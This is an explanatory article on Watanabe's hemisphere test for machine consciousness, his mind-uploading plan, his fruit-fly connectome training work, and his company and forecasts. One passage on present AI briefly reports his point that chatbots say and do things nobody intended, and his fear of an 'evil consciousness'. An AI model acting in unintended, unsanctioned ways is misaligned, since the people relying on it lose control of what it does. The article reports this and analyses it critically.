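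He meant his chaotic fluctuations to explain how. They would cross from one hemisphere to the other, but nobody could reconstruct the original pattern from them, because that would require knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision. He therefore held that they carried no information "in the normal sense".

This doesn't work as it stands. If the fluctuations reliably lead the subject to say "first pattern" for one and "second pattern" for the other, they carry information about the patterns, even if an outside observer couldn't decode it. The biological hemisphere might then use that information to produce the whole experience, so the objection still applies. If the fluctuations don't reliably affect what the subject says, the subject cannot report the result.

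He also proposed an easier experiment on animals with two biological hemispheres. Researchers would cut the natural connections and replace them with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match objects across the two halves of its visual field with the full link but not with the filtered one, he would count that as strong support for his hypothesis. That result would show that the fluctuations were useful, but they might be useful only as signals. The experiment would also rely on the kind of behavioural evidence he rejects for machines.

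In his later accounts, including the OIST notice and his faculty page, he bases the test on the master-master premise instead. This is a better foundation, but the premise describes only what a hemisphere does when it has a conscious partner. It leaves open what the same hemisphere could do if an unconscious partner sent it a steady supply of suitable signals. People who have lost a hemisphere generally cannot see the opposite half of the visual field, which shows that the remaining hemisphere does not fill in the scene unaided, but in the test it would receive signals from its partner.

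As a control, the researchers could record everything the machine sent across the interface while the cup was in view, then switch the machine off and replay the recording. If the subject still saw the whole cup, the signals alone would have been enough to produce the experience. If the cup vanished, Watanabe's interpretation would look stronger, though not certain, because a recording cannot respond to signals from the biological side as a working machine would.

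### Are split-brain patients really of two minds?

The master-master premise is disputed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could respond to objects anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand. On the older account, the speaking hemisphere should have known nothing of objects on the left. The patients still could not compare an object on one side with an object on the other. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017), a paper on quantum theory that discusses the brain's two hemispheres, summarizes the new view as "divided perception but undivided consciousness". It also notes a suggestion by Corballis and colleagues that connections below the cortex, which the surgery leaves in place, may combine information from the two hemispheres.

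How much this weakens Watanabe's argument depends on why consciousness stayed undivided. If the deeper connections joined two streams of experience, both hemispheres could still be masters, and the practical lesson would be that a machine might need those connections too. If there was only ever one stream, drawing on processing in both hemispheres, the premise would be false. A subject who saw the blue cup would then learn only that the machine could supply useful signals.

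The challenge rests on only two patients, and ordinary cueing of the kind the head-nodders used is hard to rule out, but it is serious enough that the premise needs a defence. Watanabe's public statements from 2022 keep to the older interpretation. He told Tada that the two hemispheres "independently possess consciousness". The profile in Research Features presents Sperry's work as proof of two streams of consciousness and describes intact brains as "not so far from that configuration".

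### Would a law explain anything?

Even a perfect test would leave a philosophical question open. If every machine with a generative model passed and every machine without one failed, we would know when experience occurs, but we might still wonder why running such a model should feel like anything.

Watanabe replies that this asks more of consciousness than anyone asks of physics. Once we accept that the science needs a basic law, he told Research Features, the explanatory gap and the hard problem "vanish into thin air". The abstract of his 2024 article makes the more modest claim that such laws can "bridge" the gap. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem, also thinks that basic laws connect physical processes with experience. But he regards them as an addition to physics that the hard problem makes necessary, not as a reason to think there was no problem.

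In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam separates two difficulties. The first is that consciousness might still seem mysterious after science had a theory of it. The second is that our limited access to experience makes it hard to choose between theories. Watanabe's natural-law argument is a reasonable answer to the first for anyone willing to accept some mystery at the foundation of a science. He has more to prove on the second, which his hemisphere test addresses.

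A single success would not establish a law. Watanabe wants to start from the wiring of a human brain and train the network until it behaves like one, so a machine that passed would resemble a brain in many ways, any of which might be the reason it was conscious. To show that the generative model was responsible, researchers would have to build some variants that lacked the model but were otherwise as similar as possible, and others in which they changed different features. If the machines were conscious whenever they had the model and not otherwise, that would be considerably better evidence than a correlation, because it would show the effect of an intervention.

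### Present AI and the risks

Watanabe's clearest statement on existing AI is *AI consciousness and neuroscientifically plausible “seamless” mind-uploading*, published in the magazine *Open Access Government* (Watanabe, 2023). He asked whether AI was already conscious and answered "probably not", but expected that it would be at some point, given substantial resources. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but by his own argument ability is not evidence of experience, so their progress is no reason to change the answer.

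His remarks on danger are looser. In July 2022 he warned Tada that even a slight mistake in putting a human mind into a machine could let in an "evil consciousness". He thought conscious machines should follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, and pointed to chatbots that say and do things nobody intended. Chatbots are an odd example, because if they are probably not conscious, they show that a machine can misbehave without consciousness, and that making a machine safe is a separate problem from finding out whether it has experiences. Asimov's laws are not much of a solution either, since many of Asimov's own stories are about how they go wrong.

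Since 2024 Watanabe has been involved in more systematic work on the risks. *Dystopia Ethics* (Ota, 2024) describes a publicly funded Japanese project, running until 2026, on technologies that could blur the boundaries of the self. Koji Ota of the University of Tsukuba leads the project. One group studies direct communication between brains, another studies the cultivation of human tissue, and a third is developing a concept of the self that could accommodate such technologies. Watanabe leads the group studying the ethical and social implications of uploading, in particular whether the person who comes out of the procedure is the same one who went in.

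## What does he do now, and how far has the work got?

Watanabe is still an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, now in the engineering school's Department of Systems Innovation. His laboratory's website has "mind-uploading" in its address. The site's 2026 news lists new students, a journal paper and several conference talks, but no change in his post.

His faculty page describes three projects. The first is to build a large spiking network that might be conscious. The second is the hemisphere test, in which a person would connect such a machine to half of their brain. The third is to develop an interface that could make the connection. Uploading would take two further steps, moving the person's memories into the machine and then letting the biological brain die. So far the laboratory has published early work on the network, using the wiring of a fruit fly, and the rest is still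 a proposal.

### From a brain to a machine

In Watanabe's plan for mind uploading, the person stays alive until the machine is ready to take over. Most other schemes start by scanning a dead person's brain and running a copy of it, and he objects that the person who died would not be the one who lived on. He set out the steps of his plan in a 2022 profile in Research Features. An older University of Tokyo page for his laboratory labels the profile "a commercial article", so its praise should be given little weight, but it is useful as a record of his own account.

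The machine would be based on a map of somebody else's brain. To make the map, technicians would slice a donated brain, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, stack the images and trace every fibre. The map, called a connectome, would show which neurons connect to which but not how strong each connection is, so training would have to supply the strengths. Watanabe suggests showing the network "a life's worth of video material" and giving it a virtual body if it turns out to need one. If the result behaved enough like a human brain, he expects a "neutral" consciousness to appear, one without any particular person's memories. He regards this as the hardest part of the scheme.

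A surgeon would then cut the fibres between the living person's hemispheres and put the interface in the gap. This would pair the left biological hemisphere with a machine right hemisphere, and the right biological hemisphere with a machine left one. For a while there would be two brains, each half living and half machine, and if Watanabe is right about split brains, each would have its own stream of consciousness.

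Memories would be transferred to the machine by being recalled. When someone remembered a childhood kitchen, for example, the machine half would take part in the recollection and store it by a process modelled on how brains consolidate memories. Electrical stimulation could force the recall of memories that did not come up naturally. Nobody has shown that a memory can pass from a brain to a machine this way. It is also unclear what would happen to things people don't recall as episodes, such as the ability to ride a bicycle or a short temper. Watanabe told Tada that uploading would include emotions as well as memories, but the mechanism he describes is for memories.

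At the end, the biological hemispheres would stop working, and the two machine hemispheres would carry on and later be joined to each other. Watanabe compares this to split-brain surgery, in which both streams of consciousness continue from the original and there is no moment of death. MinD in a Device (2019), a company he helped found, compared it in a press release to a stroke that destroys one hemisphere while the person lives on in the other.

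Both comparisons are limited because the hemisphere that survives a stroke has been part of the person's brain since birth, while the machine hemisphere would be new and hold a generic mind plus whatever had been copied into it. A gradual handover might well feel continuous, but, as with the dead-brain schemes, whether the person had survived would still depend on how much was copied and whether copying is enough.

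### An interface in the cut

The interface would be a flat chip with electrodes on both sides, one side facing each hemisphere. Watanabe wants to place it across the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles of fibres that also link the hemispheres, the anterior and posterior commissures. A device that could read from and write to every fibre in all three might substitute for a missing hemisphere.

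Most brain implants put electrodes into grey matter, where the cell bodies are. Watanabe rejects this for writing information into the brain, citing a 2009 paper in *Neuron* by Histed, Bonin and Reid. They stimulated the cortex of mice and cats through a fine electrode and watched which neurons responded. The responding neurons were sparsely scattered, some of them far from the tip, because the current excited fibres passing close to the electrode. An experimenter trying to activate a chosen group of neurons will therefore activate an unpredictable assortment. In a bundle of fibres, by contrast, a small enough electrode could in principle activate one fibre without activating its neighbours.

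This finding is a good reason to doubt that ordinary electrodes could write detailed messages into the cortex. It doesn't support Watanabe's stronger claim that his interface is "likely the only plausible method" for adequate communication between brains and devices. It concerns only writing, and grey-matter electrodes can read signals well enough for paralysed people to move a cursor. Optogenetics, which Watanabe's team used in mice, can also target chosen neurons, although it requires changing their genes.

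His design has serious difficulties of its own. Nerve fibres in the adult mammalian brain regrow very poorly after a cut, so Watanabe proposes coating the chip with living tissue for the cut fibres to grow onto and grip. He has not published a demonstration that they would do so, let alone that each would settle on its own electrode.

Writing signals into a hemisphere looks harder than reading them from it. The fibres that carry signals into the left hemisphere belong to neurons in the right. When a surgeon cuts one, the part on the left is separated from its cell body and normally degenerates over the following weeks or months. The coating might help the outgoing fibres, which are still attached to their cell bodies. For the incoming ones, the interface would have to keep the severed parts alive or grow new fibres that reach the old targets.

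The scale is also daunting. The human corpus callosum has roughly 200 million fibres in a cross-section of about six square centimetres, so giving each fibre its own electrode would mean placing electrodes less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart. A cruder device might be enough for some medical uses, but Watanabe's test depends on copying the natural connection closely.

The recent papers on his laboratory's publication list include no test of the interface in animals, which would have to come before any trial on people.

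### Training the wiring of a fly

Work on the network is further along, though on a far smaller brain. Researchers have mapped the connections of an entire adult fruit fly, and Watanabe and his students have been training models of its optic lobe, which processes vision. They take the wiring from anatomy and use training to fill in the properties missing from the map, the same approach he proposes for people.

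Another group had published a trained model of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. They taught it to estimate motion by giving it the correct speed and direction of movement at every point in each piece of video. A real fly never gets these correct answers, and Watanabe's group wanted a network that could learn from the images alone.

Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe (2025), in *Training the Drosophila Connectome as an Autoencoder*, took the untrained version of that model and added a set of "phantom" photoreceptors. These received no light, only feedback from deeper in the network, and were trained to match the activity of the real photoreceptors, which do respond to light. This made the model an autoencoder, a network that learns by reproducing its own input, so the image had to travel into the network and back out.

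After training the model, the team looked at its T4 cells, which in living flies respond to bright edges moving in particular directions. The model's T4 cells also became sensitive to direction, but their preferred directions did not match those of real flies.

A second version had to predict. Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe (2025), in *Unsupervised Future-Predictive Learning in the Connectome-Constrained Drosophila Optical Lobe*, trained the network to minimize

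error = average of ‖ I(t) + B(t) − I(t + Δt) ‖²

where I(t) is the image now, B(t) is the feedback that the network sends to its input layer, and Δt is three video frames, or 60 milliseconds. If one point has a brightness of 0.2 now and will have 0.5 in 60 milliseconds, the feedback there should be 0.3. To get this right across a whole scene, the network has to pick up how things are moving. This resembles a very small generative model, with deeper layers anticipating what the senses are about to deliver.

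The team then showed the network bright and dark edges moving in 12 directions. As in real flies, T4 cells responded to bright edges and T5 cells to dark ones. In real flies, each type also has four subtypes that prefer directions 90 degrees apart, but the model did not separate these subtypes. Response strength was also very uneven, with plotted values below 0.1 for one T4 subtype and in the tens for another. Nishiura and colleagues described the result as partial and suggested that the prediction task does not push the cells strongly enough towards distinct directions. They did not report the same test on an untrained network, so it is hard to know how much of the split between bright and dark came from learning and how much from the wiring.

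That model covers 64 cell types, and all cells of a type share the same settings. In *Connectome-Constrained Unsupervised Learning Reveals Emergent Visual Representations in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2025), Toyoda, Nishiura and colleagues modelled the whole right optic lobe, with about 45,000 neurons and over 4.5 million connections, and let training adjust the connection strengths. The network learned to reproduce its input accurately. Cells in the deeper layers were moderately active, and their activity settled when the image stayed still. Training with small time offsets also improved the network's short-term predictions.

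In *Developing a Digital Twin of the Drosophila Optical Lobe* (Toyoda, Nishiura and Watanabe, 2025), a poster on the same work, the team said they were aiming for a "digital twin" of the lobe. They are still some way from one. A network with millions of adjustable connections can learn to copy images in many ways, most of them probably unlike a fly's. Toyoda and colleagues did not compare the activity of the network's simulated cells with recordings from real fly cells.

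The third approach used no phantom cells. In *Estimating the Synaptic Efficacies of the Drosophila Optical Lobe Full Connectome*, Kai, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) chose two neighbouring kinds of cell, L1 and C3, and trained the network to make their outputs agree, treating any difference as a prediction error. The error fell to a very low value when the starting synaptic strengths came from the connectome, but training had trouble converging when they were random. Kai and colleagues took this as a hint that the fly's wiring already contains something like predictive coding, in which the brain is thought to pass on the errors in its own predictions.

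Two cells' outputs can also match simply because both cells have stopped responding to anything. In *Predictive Coding in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Kai, Nishiura and colleagues (2025) found that with some settings neurons gave a constant output whatever the input. They chose settings that avoided this and reported that other cells behaved appropriately, but a low error on its own is weak evidence that the network has learned to see. The comparison with random connection strengths also needs care, because a random network can be hard to train for reasons other than lacking a fly's particular wiring, such as signals that die out or explode. A stronger control would shuffle the connections while keeping the number and strength of each neuron's links the same.

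The group has shown that a network with a real brain's wiring can learn from raw images and pick up some of the right properties, but the group has not yet produced a network whose cells behave like the fly's. The work is also still very far from the uploading plan. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly two million times as many as the biggest of these models. The networks in the Nishiura and Kai papers also pass along continuous values, whereas Watanabe's plan calls for spikes.

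### Rats and reaction strength

The laboratory's 2026 journal paper belongs to a different line of work, a collaboration with Nelson Totah that was led from outside the laboratory. Totah also worked on the mouse illusion study. In *Aberrant prefrontal activity and arousal level correlate with action initiation*, Klein, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) trained male rats on a treadmill to respond to one stimulus and hold back for another. They fixed the rats' heads in place so that they could record single neurons in the cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, and used running speed to measure how vigorously the rats responded.

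When a rat made the wrong response, neurons tied to that response had often become active at the wrong time. Stronger mistimed activity went with more vigorous mistakes, and more aroused rats also responded more vigorously. These are correlations, because the team did not alter the activity to see whether behaviour changed. The paper adds to knowledge of how brains turn signals into actions but has no direct bearing on uploading.

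### Would the uploaded person be the same one?

Watanabe studies this question for the Dystopia Ethics project, which is named after its method. According to the project's Japanese summary, the researchers work out in advance how a technology could ruin people's sense of self, then work backwards from that picture to describe a self that could live with the technology. Watanabe's group plans to consider his procedure in detail, follow a single consciousness as it shifts from two hemispheres to one, and examine the ethical effects in terms of identity and continuity, according to KAKEN. The funding should run out in March 2027, at the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

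Philosophers often discuss uploading without saying how it would work, so it helps to have the inventor in charge. But he also hopes to use the procedure, and the study he leads of what it would do to people starts by supposing that it succeeds.

Much of the philosophical work that the laboratory lists is by a master's student, Shunsuke Sasaki. He has presented to the project on redefining identity, survival and death, and in 2026 had papers accepted at three philosophy conferences. One of the papers is "Fission and the Fear of Death". Philosophers use "fission" to mean one person becoming two. Watanabe's procedure involves fission because cutting the brain in two and connecting each half to a machine would leave two candidates for being the original person.

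The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who made such cases famous, argued that the original cannot be identical to both, since they are not identical to each other, but that this need not be as bad as death. He thought that what matters is relation R, in which the later person's memories, intentions and character are connected to the earlier person's by the right kind of cause. Judging by the titles, Sasaki proposes to define that cause using interventionism, the theory that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second.

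This bears on Watanabe's case for his own method. If someone's memories had been slightly different before the upload, the machine's memories would be different too, so the link looks causal in the required sense. But the same is true of a copy made from a dead brain, which Watanabe says would not be you. To keep the distinction, he needs to explain why a gradual transfer has the right kind of cause and a scan does not. The natural candidate is an unbroken stream of experience, but dreamless sleep and anaesthesia seem to interrupt that stream, and people survive both.

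### The books of 2024 and 2025

Watanabe has made the case to Japanese readers in several popular books. *意識の脳科学* ("The Brain Science of Consciousness"), a 385-page book published in June 2024, has a subtitle about opening the door to "digital immortality". The publisher's blurb describes a move from the science of consciousness to uploading it. The National Diet Library lists the publisher as Kodansha, while the laboratory's list gives Chuokoron-Shinsha. Kodansha is almost certainly correct, because the library places the book in a numbered Kodansha series. Chuokoron-Shinsha published his 2017 book, which may explain the discrepancy.

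He published two more books in 2025. He wrote *意識の不思議* ("The Wonder of Consciousness", Chikuma Shobo) alone and *意識はどこからやってくるのか* ("Where Does Consciousness Come From?", Hayakawa) with the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara.

### The company and the forecasts

Watanabe founded MinD in a Device in December 2018 with Tsubasa Nakamura, a former Toyota project manager who became its chief executive. Watanabe was technical adviser. The company announced its first outside investment in March 2019, from the technology investor Tomy Kamada and others, and said it aimed to upload human consciousness within 20 years.

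Its first product was to be more ordinary, an AI system built on a generative model. The company gave the example of medical imaging, where the system would help doctors read scans by combining knowledge of how a disease develops and how a scanner turns a lesion into an image. It named Fujitsu and Nagoya University as partners and listed self-driving vehicles and aviation among other possible markets. Converting the AI into a spiking network and connecting it to a brain would come later.

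The company's present state is unclear. An undated StartupBlink directory entry, *MinD in a Device*, lists one to ten employees and gives no funding figure. It describes a business making devices to improve mental performance and does not mention uploading or medical images. Directory descriptions of small companies are often unreliable, so this is weak evidence that the company has changed direction. The entry also gives no evidence that the large-scale research promised in 2019 took place.

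Watanabe and the company have made several forecasts:

| When and where | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019, MinD in a Device | Aims to upload human consciousness within 20 years | 2039 |
| 2022, Research Features | Hardware may be ready "in a decade or so" if the interface goes well | About 2032 |
| July 2022, Tada | Hopes for the interface within 20 years | 2042 |
| 2023, Watanabe | AI will become conscious "at some point", given substantial resources | None |

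The company's 2019 goal covered the whole procedure. In 2022 Watanabe hoped to have the interface alone by a later date, so if that takes the full 20 years, the company will miss its target. His two statements from 2022 are also hard to reconcile, because the hardware that might be ready in a decade includes the interface. The shorter figure is probably the best case, and it leaves out tuning the network until it becomes conscious, which he called the actual challenge. The company gave its 2019 figure while announcing a funding round, which is a reason to give it less weight than his later remarks.

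Other neuroscientists take the subject seriously without adopting his timetable. MIT's McGovern Institute published *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, in which six of its researchers discuss the technical and philosophical obstacles to a process the article calls "hypothetical".
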